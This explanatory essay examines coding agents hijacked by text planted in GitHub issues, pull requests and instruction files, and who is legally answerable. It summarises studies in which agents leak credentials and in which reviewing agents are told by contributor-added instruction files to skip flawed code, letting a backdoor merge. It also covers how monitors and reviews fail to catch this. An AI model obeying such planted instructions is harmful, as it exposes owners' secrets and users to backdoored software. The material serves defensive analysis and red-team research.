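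Removing this information before the review works better than asking the model to disregard it, at least for some tools. *When AI Agrees Too Much* tested AI reviewers on pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities and surrounded the code with persuasive text. Claude Code caught all 17 once the researchers removed the pull request's description and either the commit message or the code comments. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, could still be misled by whichever of those two remained. An AI reviewer doesn't need the author's name to judge whether a login check accepts the wrong password. Human investigators still need the name later, so a project should hide it from the reviewing model but keep it in the project's history.

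### Putting the agent's name on the record

Several efforts aim to make agents identifiable, which would at least help with agents that work under a developer's name. The simplest is to label each commit, but a label is reliable only if whoever writes it is honest. *Agents on the Patch Path* counts a commit as an agent's if its message credits a known agent or its author's or committer's name matches a list of known bots. It does not check that name with GitHub, so it treats a match as the agent's *declared* participation. This method misses agents that leave no label and can include people who pretend to be agents.

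GitHub's signature is a stronger label because it shows that the commit came from the agent. Signing also means that the cloud agent can now work in repositories that accept only signed commits, which it could not do at all until April 2026. Its commits meet that requirement whether or not planted text has influenced the agent.

Tokens can also name the agent and its principal, the person it acts for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published in 2020 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines how a token can include a subject field for the person whose authority is being used and an actor field for whoever is using it. In the login example, the subject would be the maintainer and the actor would be the coding agent. Newer IETF drafts propose adapting this kind of delegation to AI agents. With such a token, a log can separate what the maintainer did from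 what an agent did for the maintainer, which isn't possible when they share a credential.

However, the token would not identify the outsider, because the company creates it when the run starts, before the agent has opened the issue containing the outsider's text.

SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, covers later steps. It is best known for provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how software was built. Its newer source track calls for the platform that hosts the code to provide similar evidence of how each revision came about, and the track's strictest level requires approval by a second person. For the hijacked login check, this evidence would correctly show an identified agent, a proper review and an untampered build.

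These records would still shorten an investigation. If the company can trust that the agent made the commit with its own token, it can stop suspecting its developers and looking for a stolen password, and instead examine the text the agent read, if someone saved it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this problem more directly in a February 2026 concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST asks for views on how to identify agents, limit prompt injection, and keep tamper-proof logs that tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. In the login example, such a log would lead back to the maintainer, who authorised the agent to work on the issue but did not know it contained other instructions.

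## Who is answerable for the harm?

After describing how the compiler destroyed Tymshare's billing records, Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" but never names anyone. He clears the code that wrote the output, then turns to what the company could change. He doesn't discuss whether the customer who typed in the billing file's name did anything wrong. Leaving the question open is reasonable in a paper about operating systems, but courts and companies whose customers have lost money need an answer.

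Blame can mean three things. A person causes a harm if it would not have happened without something they did. They are at fault if they meant the harm or did not take the care they should have. They are liable if the law or a contract makes them pay for it or face punishment. In the login example, the outsider, the maintainer who assigned the issue, the administrator who gave the agent its permissions, the reviewer who missed the extra condition and the firms that built the agent and its model all helped to cause the harm, but fewer of them are at fault. Liability can exist without fault, as when a careful manufacturer must pay for a defective product, and a contract can protect a careless vendor from liability.

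Only the outsider meant any harm. Among the others, the organisation that decided what the agent could read and do is usually the most responsible, although the vendor shares the fault if it supplied unsafe defaults or failed to disclose a weakness it knew about.

### Who can be punished in each case

With an insider, cause, fault and liability mostly fall on one person. The developer who added the condition knew that the company would have refused, so the company can dismiss them, sue them and report them to the police. The company's own liability may be limited. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge and not his employer's business.

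A credential thief is also plainly guilty. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists unauthorised access and trafficking in passwords among the offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. The victim may share some fault if they guarded the credential badly. A developer who left a token in a script they shared was careless, but it is hard to call the axios maintainer careless, because attackers deceived them with a staged company and a video meeting.

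The hijacked agent has no guilty intent, and nobody can fine or imprison it. The company can't use the Morrisons defence, since the agent has no grudge and is doing the job the company gave it.

Criminal law has long dealt with people who use someone innocent to commit a crime. If a poisoner gives a nurse a lethal dose labelled as medicine, the law treats the poisoner as the killer and the nurse as an "innocent agent". US federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if the instigator did it directly. Blaming the person who planted the text that hijacked a coding agent follows the same principle, but it is unclear whether computer-misuse statutes, which were written around people who log in to machines, cover what that person did.

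### Is it a crime to post the text?

No UK or US court appears to have ruled on someone who only posted text that an authorised agent then acted on. Four offences come closest to covering this conduct.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | The accused caused a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access that they knew was unauthorised | Whether inviting the public to post issues implies consent |
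| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | The accused knowingly did an unauthorised act, intending to impair a program or data or being reckless about it | Whether leaking a key impairs anything |
| US CFAA, subsection (a)(2) | The accused intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorised access, and obtained information | Whether the accused accessed the computer at all |
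| US CFAA, subsection (a)(5)(A) | The accused knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally caused damage without authorisation | Whether the agent's own choices break the link to the accused |

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* seems to fit better, because the accused need not log in to anything. Under section 17, a person secures access to a program if they alter it by causing a computer to perform a function. An outsider whose issue leads the agent to rewrite the login function seems to have done this. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so the Act could also cover someone who posts the same text on a thousand projects. A failed attack might count too, because posting an issue makes GitHub's computers perform a function, and the offence requires only the intent to secure access.

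The agent's permission to edit the code would probably not help the outsider. For section 3, the Act treats causing an act as doing it, and the act is unauthorised if the person who caused it had neither the right to decide whether it could be done nor the consent of someone who did. Whether the edit was authorised therefore depends on what the outsider was allowed to do, which is close to Hardy's point about whose authority the compiler was using.

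The outsider's best defence is that the company consented by inviting strangers to post issues and setting an agent to work on them. The closest British authority is the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). After a company fired 16-year-old David Lennon, he used a mail-bombing program to flood it with emails. A lower court dismissed the charge, reasoning that the company's servers existed to receive email. The High Court disagreed, holding that the company's consent did not cover emails sent to disrupt the system. Mr Justice Jack compared the company to a householder who lets visitors walk up the path but does not consent to burglars or to having the letter box choked with rubbish. Lord Justice Keene added that leaving a server open to all senders does not imply consent to being overwhelmed.

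Mr Justice Jack also suggested asking what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked permission first. An outsider who openly asked the company to let their account in with any password would expect a refusal. The analogy is limited, though, because Lennon's emails did their damage by arriving, whereas an issue does no harm until an agent acts on it. The decision also established only that Lennon had a case to answer, under a version of section 3 that Parliament has since replaced.

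If a human reviewer merged the change, the outsider could argue that someone entitled to consent did so. The prosecution could reply that the reviewer agreed to a repair and never noticed the backdoor. The prosecution's argument seems better, though a court might disagree if the pull request openly described the extra condition.

In the United States, the main obstacle to holding the attacker liable is the word "access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and compared this to a gate that is either up or down. Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that someone who plants text never passes a gate, because they write in a place open to them and the agent, which has permission to be there, acts on the text.

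The law professor Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that prompt injection can be unauthorised access, mainly by analogy with SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr calls "unauthorized and illegal". The analogy weakens Khanna's argument, since in SQL injection too the attacker types into a public field and the database runs the injected command with its own permissions. But Kilovaty's examples involve users talking a chatbot out of its own restrictions, not text planted for someone else's agent. He also cites Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump". Software that keeps outsiders' comments from the agent looks like a barrier, while a model's habit of refusing odd requests may be only a speed bump. A company that let its agent read everything might therefore have a weaker case in the US, though Lord Justice Keene's remark suggests that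 this would matter less in England.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI agents under this law. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user, and Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the assistant worked through the user's own browser, and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court held that, on these facts, the user was the one accessing Amazon. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), it called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes."

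Both sides in a hijack case could use this ruling. The defence could say that the maintainer started the agent and so accessed the code, with permission. Prosecutors could answer that the outsider took over the tool and used it. The court didn't have to choose between these arguments, because nobody had hijacked Perplexity's assistant. It also set aside only a preliminary injunction and limited its holding to the facts before it. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that the judges relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. An outsider's lawyer would also rely on that rule.

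Subsection (a)(5)(A) avoids the problem because it does not require access. An issue is surely information, so Khanna's doubt that ordinary language counts as a "program, information, code, or command" seems misplaced. A better objection is that the agent decided for itself what to do with the text. But the outsider wrote the text to bring about that decision, much as the poisoner relied on the nurse. A secret way past the login check plausibly counts as damage, which the CFAA defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A leaked key fits less well, because copying a key leaves the original intact. Once the outsider uses the key, though, it becomes an ordinary case of unauthorised access.

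Even a clear offence may go unpunished. The outsider may be abroad, the account may belong to someone else, and the text that hijacked the agent may be gone. Victims will then seek redress from people they can find.

### The developer who started the agent

The maintainer who assigned the issue had the last easy chance to read it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also ties an agent's actions to the person who directs it. Mike Masnick states the consequence in the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might." If a hijacked agent broke into another company's system, that company could accuse the agent's user first.

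A criminal charge against the maintainer should fail, because both countries' statutes require intent or knowledge that a deceived maintainer does not have. An accusation of carelessness is more plausible, but the maintainer was using the agent as the company intended, and the outsider may have hidden the request from human readers.

One might still think the maintainer should have given the agent clearer or more cautious instructions. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers copied 20 real projects, planted code in the copies that tried to send out a secret, and had a coding agent do ordinary work in them. The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, varying the task, the wording of the request and any extra guidance. The researchers based the wording styles on real requests posted on social media.

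The task mattered most:

| Task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agent also warned users less often when running tests (about 8% of cases) than when setting up a project (31%). The researchers suggest that it treats a setup file as something to inspect and a test file as something to run.

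Wording made much less difference. Very short, vague requests lowered the success rate from 24.2% to 19.4%, and hurried requests full of typing errors raised it to 26.2%, an increase that could easily be chance. The drop is doubtful too. Zhu and colleagues chose the three styles because they had stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which tends to exaggerate differences, and the result (p = 0.036) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three styles. They also give two opposite explanations for the drop. They suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more and so find the poisoned files, but they also describe a case where the agent did less, making 37 tool calls instead of 52, and never reached the malicious code.

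Explicit security rules made the agent raise more alerts but did not reliably stop the attacks, often because the alerts came after the code had run. A developer who tells the agent to be careful may therefore be no safer.

These results give little support for blaming a developer's phrasing. They give somewhat more for blaming a developer who has an agent run an unfamiliar project's tests with no safeguards, although running tests is one of the most ordinary requests. The study is limited as evidence about the login example because its attacker could change any file in the repository and sought only to leak data, and the agent could act without asking for approval. An approval step might change the results, and whether there is one often depends on the employer.

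### The organisation that set the permissions

The organisation chose to let strangers' text reach an agent that could do harm, and it could have chosen otherwise without understanding how language models work. Cline's maintainers let any GitHub user start an agent that could run commands. They also left the weakness in place for over five weeks after Khan first reported it, which made the risk much harder to excuse.

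US courts often test for negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, an approach that goes back to Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Failing to take the precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the reduction it brings in the probability of harm, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that letting only maintainers start the agent costs $2,000 a year in extra work and removes a 1% yearly chance of a successful hijack. For a company that would lose $1 million, the expected saving is $10,000, so it should pay for the precaution. For a hobby project that would lose $10,000, the saving is only $100. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same settings could be negligent at one project and reasonable at another. The loss should include harm to other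 people, which makes popular packages a far more serious case than their maintainers' own losses suggest.

Khanna wants the law to impose a duty of care on everyone who deploys agents. He points to the Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, which the agency had accused of failing to protect customers against SQL injection. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because prompt injection has no fix as reliable as those for SQL injection. A fair duty would have to cover the access an organisation gives its agent, not whether an attack ever succeeds.

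The organisation's best defence is that it relied on the vendor. A small team can't measure how well a model resists planted text, and may reasonably assume that the default settings are safe. Volunteers who give software away can also point to their open-source licences, which normally disclaim liability to users.

### The vendor that sells the agent

The vendor knows more about the weakness than its customers do, and it chooses the default settings. In April 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* described how three vendors handled reports from the researcher Aonan Guan. He and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had shown that planted text could make each company's agent on GitHub disclose keys or tokens. They called the technique Comment and Control, also the title of the paper by Fendley and colleagues.

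| Vendor | How it classified the report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Critical, raised from 9.3 to 9.4 on a ten-point severity scale | $100 |
| GitHub (owned by Microsoft) | At first a "known issue" that it could not reproduce | $500 |
| Google | No rating reported | $1,337 |

The figure for Google's payment comes from Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. The Next Web describes the payment as undisclosed. Techzine also reports that GitHub called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation" before it reopened the report and paid.

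The lack of public notice matters more than the small payments. According to The Next Web, none of the three vendors published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that lets scanning tools flag a known flaw, though Anthropic did add to the security section of its documentation. A customer running an older version might never learn of the problem, and it is unfair to blame them for not acting on it.

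In the vendor's defence, the customer decides which secrets and tools to connect. GitHub reasonably attributes the weakness to the way the agent works, since no patch removes it entirely. But a vendor can warn people about a limitation it has already identified.

Contracts usually favour the vendor, whatever the merits of the claim. Standard business terms for AI tools typically make the customer responsible for checking the output and for how it uses the service. They also cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year, which would be $240 on a $20-a-month plan. People outside the contract never agreed to the cap, but to sue for negligence they would have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care. Courts are often reluctant to find one for purely financial losses.

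### The company that trained the model

An agent's vendor may train the model itself or buy it from someone else. The argument for blaming the model's developer is that the confusion happens inside the model, which only the developer can retrain. Yang and colleagues also found that the attack success rate depended much more on the model than on the program around it.

However, a model can't affect a repository until someone connects it to tools, and its developer may not know who has done so. The developer also can't offer a model that never fails. The developer would be more clearly at fault if it advertised the model as safe to use on text from strangers without other safeguards, or hid test results that suggested otherwise.

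### What EU law adds

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and they must inform affected users. A final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and one on an incident is due a month after the notification. The Act's main requirements for secure design do not apply until 11 December 2027, and it excludes most free software shared non-commercially.

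The duty would probably not have covered the Comment and Control reports, because it applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. If criminals used such a flaw against customers, calling it an architectural limitation would be a weak excuse, since the Act defines a vulnerability to include any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. An unauthorised release like the one at Cline could count as a severe incident, because the definition includes incidents that could lead to malicious code running on users' systems.

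The revised Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that an attacker also contributed to the harm, or by excluding liability in a contract with the injured person. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which might include the developer of a model built into an agent. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

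However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss or corruption of data. Property used only for professional purposes is excluded, as is data used professionally at all. Neither the company with the altered login check nor a customer whose messages the outsider only read could recover their own losses this way. A customer whose family photographs the outsider deleted might have a claim against the company, because its service is software. The company could then try to recover the money from the agent's vendor, but the liability cap in their contract would probably apply.

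## Which insider-threat controls still work against a hijacked agent?

Organisations were limiting the harm a trusted person can do long before coding agents existed. In *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005) told employers to log and audit what staff do online, and to enforce separation of duties and least privilege. Separation of duties means that no one person can both make and approve a sensitive change, and least privilege means that each person has only the access their job requires. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have kept revising the guide, and the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* draws on more than 1,500 cases and recommends 21 practices. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes many of the same measures.

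The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) definition of insider threat includes unintentional harm, such as harm caused by an employee who falls for a phishing email. A hijacked agent is like that employee, so controls that limit what someone can do carry over to agents fairly well, while controls that depend on character or fear of punishment mostly do not.

| Control | What it assumes about an insider | Does a hijacked agent fit? | What would help |
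|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Barely | Attack a copy of the real setup, and repeat after every change |
| Deterrence | The person fears being caught | No | Make the people who approve the agent's work answerable for it |
| Least privilege | The organisation knows what the job requires | Mostly | Set limits for each task, and count indirect access |
| Separation of duties | The second person judges independently of the first | Only if the reviewer does not rely on the attacker's text | Keep that text away from the reviewer |
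| Behaviour monitoring | Misconduct looks different from ordinary work | Often for leaks, seldom for code | Compare actions with the task, not with past habits |
| Removing access | The culprit holds the access | No | Also remove the planted text and whatever the agent saved from it |

### Can testing replace screening?

Employers check references and criminal records because character changes slowly. Someone who has handled other people's money honestly for ten years will probably do so next month. An agent's record is much weaker evidence of how it will behave when attacked. Hidden attacks on GitHub are so rare that an agent could finish ten thousand tasks without encountering one, so a clean record wouldn't show whether it could resist them.

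Testing is a closer equivalent to screening, and in one respect it is better, because a company can try a thousand planted instructions on a copy of the agent, as an attacker can. It could not do this with a job candidate.

The test has to include the machine that the agent runs on. *GitInject* ran 69 attack attempts in live GitHub workflows, and 14 succeeded. It then put the same attempts through three simulators that security researchers use to test agents. AgentDojo, the best of the three, predicted that 10 of the 14 successful attacks would fail, and the other two predicted that all 14 would. The simulators return made-up results when an agent runs a command, so they had no stored credential for an attack to find. AgentDojo also predicted success for 8 attacks that failed in the live workflows. *GitInject* notes that nobody designed these simulators for this setting, but a company that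 relied on one would have cleared a vulnerable agent for use.

A convincing test also takes many attempts. The same researchers ran each attack five times, and they calculate that five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of working, then $n$ failures in a row rule out, at the usual 95% level, any value of $p$ for which

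$$(1-p)^n < 0.05$$

Showing that $p$ is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failed attacks in a row. Even then, the result covers only attacks that somebody thought to try.

The result may not hold for the next version of the model either. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted planted instructions that earlier Claude and GPT models had followed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the study, followed them. A company that updates its model should run the tests again, as it would vet a new employee.

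Testing can reasonably replace screening for rejecting bad agents, but a good test result is a poor reason to give an agent more access.

### Deterrence works on the people around the agent

The threat of losing a salary or going to prison does not deter an agent. Stern warnings in its instructions are not deterrence either, and they did not reliably stop attacks in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

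The people who approve the agent's work do care about consequences. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The paper proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of finished work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can, releases that depend on that work would stop until somebody understands it. The paper recommends against disciplining individuals, so that they answer candidly.

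Bodkin and colleagues designed this for laboratories that build advanced AI, where nobody has tried it yet. It would also suit a company with a coding agent, because a reviewer who might have to explain the login function a week later has a good reason to read it during review.

### Least privilege does not protect a verdict

NIST's catalogue applies least privilege to "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as to people. Least privilege doesn't depend on motive, so it suits a hijacked agent well. But the company also has to count what the agent can reach indirectly. For example, Cline's issue-reading agent could not push code, but it could probably alter files that the release workflow used.

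*GitInject* also shows where the control stops working. It tested several defences against nine attacks on agents that review pull requests. With no defence, all nine worked. Blocking the agent from running most commands stopped four of them, but also stopped the agent from doing one of the five ordinary review tasks, which needed those commands. Of the other five attacks, one ran up the owner's bill for using the model, and four persuaded the agent to give a harmful pull request a clean review.

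An agent that gives verdicts can always give the wrong one, even if it can do little else. Similarly, a coding agent needs permission to edit the login function in order to repair it, and that permission also lets it add the extra condition.

### When is a person's review independent?

Separation of duties forces an insider to recruit or deceive a colleague. It depends on the colleague having different interests and judging independently. When an agent writes the code, it is less clear who counts as the first person and who as the second.

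The maintainer who assigned the login issue did not write the code, so they could review it independently. But a dishonest maintainer could ask the agent for a backdoor and then approve it. For its own agent, GitHub has a rule that the user who asked for the work cannot approve it. If an agent works under a developer's own account, GitHub's older rule that nobody can approve their own pull request applies.

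Both rules matter only on branches that require an approving review, and they leave gaps even there. Some agents from other vendors have their own accounts, so GitHub treats the bot as the author, and the developer who started it may be able to give the one required approval. If an automation starts the agent, there may be no requester to exclude. A company can reduce the problem by requiring two human approvals for any pull request that a bot opens.

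These rules do more against an insider than against a hijack, because in a hijack the maintainer is honest and would object to the extra condition if they noticed it. Excluding the maintainer brings in another honest person, who may be misled by the same story. A reviewer who starts with the issue reads about customers who cannot log in, then the agent's account of the repair, and may mistake the extra condition for part of the repair.

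To be independent here, the reviewer must not rely on anything the attacker wrote or influenced. One way is to read the changed lines first and work out which accounts can now log in, and with what password. The reviewer still needs to know what problem the change is meant to fix, which the maintainer can state in their own words, such as "customers with an accent in their username cannot log in". Anything in the change that isn't required to fix that problem then needs an explanation.

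### How much code do people still review?

An independent reviewer still has to look at the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

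| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval with no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Nearly all of the decline in reviews was in those with written comments. The typical reviewer gave twice as many approvals without comments as before, though such approvals may still follow a careful reading.

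The earlier cost formula used an invented figure of 10% for the share of harmful changes that survive review. At this company, about a third of pull requests had no human review. If the login change were typical, it would have at least a 32% chance of surviving, unless the automated reviewer caught it. People probably look harder at login code than at most changes, so the real figure might be lower.

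He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests later reverted did not rise, which they read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also say the measure misses many kinds of defect. It would certainly miss a backdoor, because nobody reverts a change they haven't recognised as harmful. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so other firms may be less far along in adopting it.

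Open-source AI projects have kept up with code review somewhat better. Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 224 organisations on GitHub and found that people still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, as they had in early 2024. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, compared with about half in early 2024. The researchers classified these accounts by volume alone, so some may belong to very busy people who use scripts.

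Pull requests now get fewer human comments per line almost everywhere. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

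If a company cannot read every change, reviewing a random sample works badly for catching rare events. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one piece of work in ten would fail. If one change in ten thousand came from a hijacked agent, the company would need about 23,000 careful reviews for the same chance of finding one. It makes more sense to select changes for review by which files they touch. GitHub lets a project require approval from named people for particular files, so the company can insist that someone who knows the login code reads every edit to it. An attacker may respond by hiding harmful code in files that attract less attention, as Jia Tan did with test files.

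### What happens when an agent reviews the change?

Automated review filled much of the gap at the company He and colleagues studied. An AI reviewer does not get tired and can read every line, but whether it counts as a second person depends on who can influence it.

*GitInject* is the most realistic test of this so far. For each run, the researchers created a new public repository, installed an AI workflow, and submitted a malicious issue or pull request. GitHub ran the workflow as it would for any project. A program then checked the repository for signs of success, such as a token in a public comment, and deleted the repository. A favourable review of bad code leaves no such sign, so a language model judged those cases and the researchers checked each verdict by hand. They tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and repeated every attack five times.

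| Where the attacker's text was | Goal | Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | Leak a credential | 3, one per vendor | Worked against Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's agents |
| Project instruction file | Hide a flaw from the reviewer | 3, one per vendor | Worked against the same three agents |
| Pull request description | Leak a credential | 1 | Worked only against OpenAI's agent, with an old, small model |
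| Pull request description | Hide a flaw from the reviewer | 1 | Worked against some OpenAI and Google models |
| Pull request description | Run up the owner's bill | 1 | Worked against all four agents |
| Issue | Leak a credential | 1 | Failed |
| Issue | List the owner's private repositories | 1 | Worked against Cline's agent |

A project instruction file tells an agent about a project's conventions, such as how to run the tests. Agents treat the file as coming from the operator, the person or organisation that runs them, because it would be of little use if they ignored it. But the workflow loads the version of the project in the pull request, including any instruction file the contributor has just added. An outsider could therefore give orders to the agent reviewing their contribution before anyone had accepted it.

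In one scenario, the contribution added a security module with a subtle flaw and an instruction file stating that a separate team reviews that kind of code. Claude reviewed everything else and did not report the flaw. When the researchers removed the instruction file, Claude reported the flaw.

Where the attack text appeared mattered more than how it was worded. The researchers had a model rewrite two of the attacks ten ways each and tried every version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty worked from the instruction file, and none worked from the pull request description. Training had apparently made the model resist instructions in descriptions, but the software around the model presented the file as the owner's words. The researchers repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code, and both worked there too.

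In September 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues demonstrated an attack on a reviewer with more power (*What's in Your Agent's Context?*). In their test project, OpenAI's Codex reviewed every pull request, and a workflow approved and merged whatever Codex judged correct. The project's own instruction file told Codex to treat data from web requests as untrusted. A contributor then submitted a new feature containing a backdoor, along with a second instruction file that took precedence over the first. The second file excluded the new code from the review and told Codex to run only the core tests. Codex found nothing wrong, and the workflow merged the backdoor into the protected main branch. When they submitted the same code without the second file, Codex reported the backdoor and asked for changes.

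This is one worked example, and Li and colleagues give no success rate for it. They say OpenAI has since released a version of Codex that mitigates the attacks they reported. The attack only required Codex to leave a directory unread, and human maintainers often give instructions like that for good reasons. Codex did not have to approve something it had recognised as harmful, which a well-trained model might refuse to do.

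The review workflow can load instructions from the main branch and ignore any that arrive with the contribution. In the *GitInject* tests, deleting all files in the usual instruction format before the review cut successful attacks from nine to three. However, *GitInject* warns that vendors keep adding new places where agents look for instructions, so a fixed list of files to delete will go out of date. A company can also take away the reviewing agent's power to merge, which leaves the decision to a person but does not make the reviews more reliable. GitHub can hold an outsider's workflow until a maintainer approves the run, but after approval the agent is as exposed as before.

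### When author and reviewer read the same text

Two agents look like two chances to catch a bad change. Let $a$ be the probability that planted text makes the authoring agent write the extra condition, $b$ the probability that it makes the reviewing agent pass it, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two failures. The probability that both fail is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1% and the failures are independent, both agents fail in one of every 10,000 attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail in about one of every 200, fifty times as often. With a correlation of 1, the reviewer stops no additional attacks.

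The correlation is likely to be high if both agents run the same model and read the same issue. The attacker may not even need the reviewer to read the issue, because the hijacked author can influence the reviewer through the pull request's description, the code comments, and any instruction file it could add. In the *GitInject* tests, a filter that ignored contributions from outsiders stopped all nine attacks. But the hijacked agent opens its pull request from inside the company, so the company's filter won't stop it if the filter trusts the company's own agent.

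Using a different model for the review helps, though Yang and colleagues found that many attacks built for one agent also work on others. Withholding the authoring agent's prose from the reviewer probably helps more. The reviewer needs the changed code, the code around it, a sentence from the maintainer about the change's purpose, and instructions from the main branch. A hijacked author can still influence the reviewer through the names it chooses for files and functions.

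Human reviewers can have the same problem indirectly when they rely on AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. If the attacker's text reaches an agent that chooses what a person reads, it can narrow that person's review much as the instruction file narrowed Codex's.

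### What can monitoring detect?

Monitoring staff has been standard advice since the 2005 guide. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) recommends software that tracks employees' actions and correlates information about them. Monitoring works because misconduct often looks unusual. For example, a developer who has never opened the payroll system might copy all of it at three in the morning, a week after handing in their notice.

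A coding agent normally works at all hours, opens hundreds of files in minutes, runs commands constantly, and moves between unrelated parts of a project as its tasks require. A hijacked run would therefore hardly stand out by its hours, speed or breadth of activity.

Hijacks are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose a company has a thousand agent runs a day and one hijack every ten days. A monitor that catches 90% of hijacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runs would raise about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every eleven days. Only about one alarm in 110 would be real, and the people checking them would soon stop looking closely.

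A monitor does better if it ignores the agent's habits and looks for actions its task doesn't require. An agent repairing a login check has no reason to read the key for publishing software or contact an unknown server. The company can also leave a fake password where only a snooping agent would find it, and treat any attempt to use it as an attack. These alarms are rarely false, and they are good at catching leaks, which were the most common goal in the GitHub census.

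Activity monitoring would not catch a hijacked agent that adds an extra condition to a repair, because that agent reads the same files, runs the same tests and opens the same kind of pull request as one that only makes the repair. The evidence is in the code, so the monitor would have to review the code itself.

A reviewing agent that has stopped reporting flaws is even harder to notice, because an approval looks the same whether or not the agent examined everything. The company could run each review a second time without the contributor's instructions and descriptions, as the *GitInject* researchers did to prove their attacks. If the two reviews disagree, a person should look. This doubles the cost of the review, which is usually small compared with the cost of an engineer's time. The company could also put known flaws into test pull requests and check that the agent still finds them. Bodkin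 and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI laboratories to test whether their oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage research.

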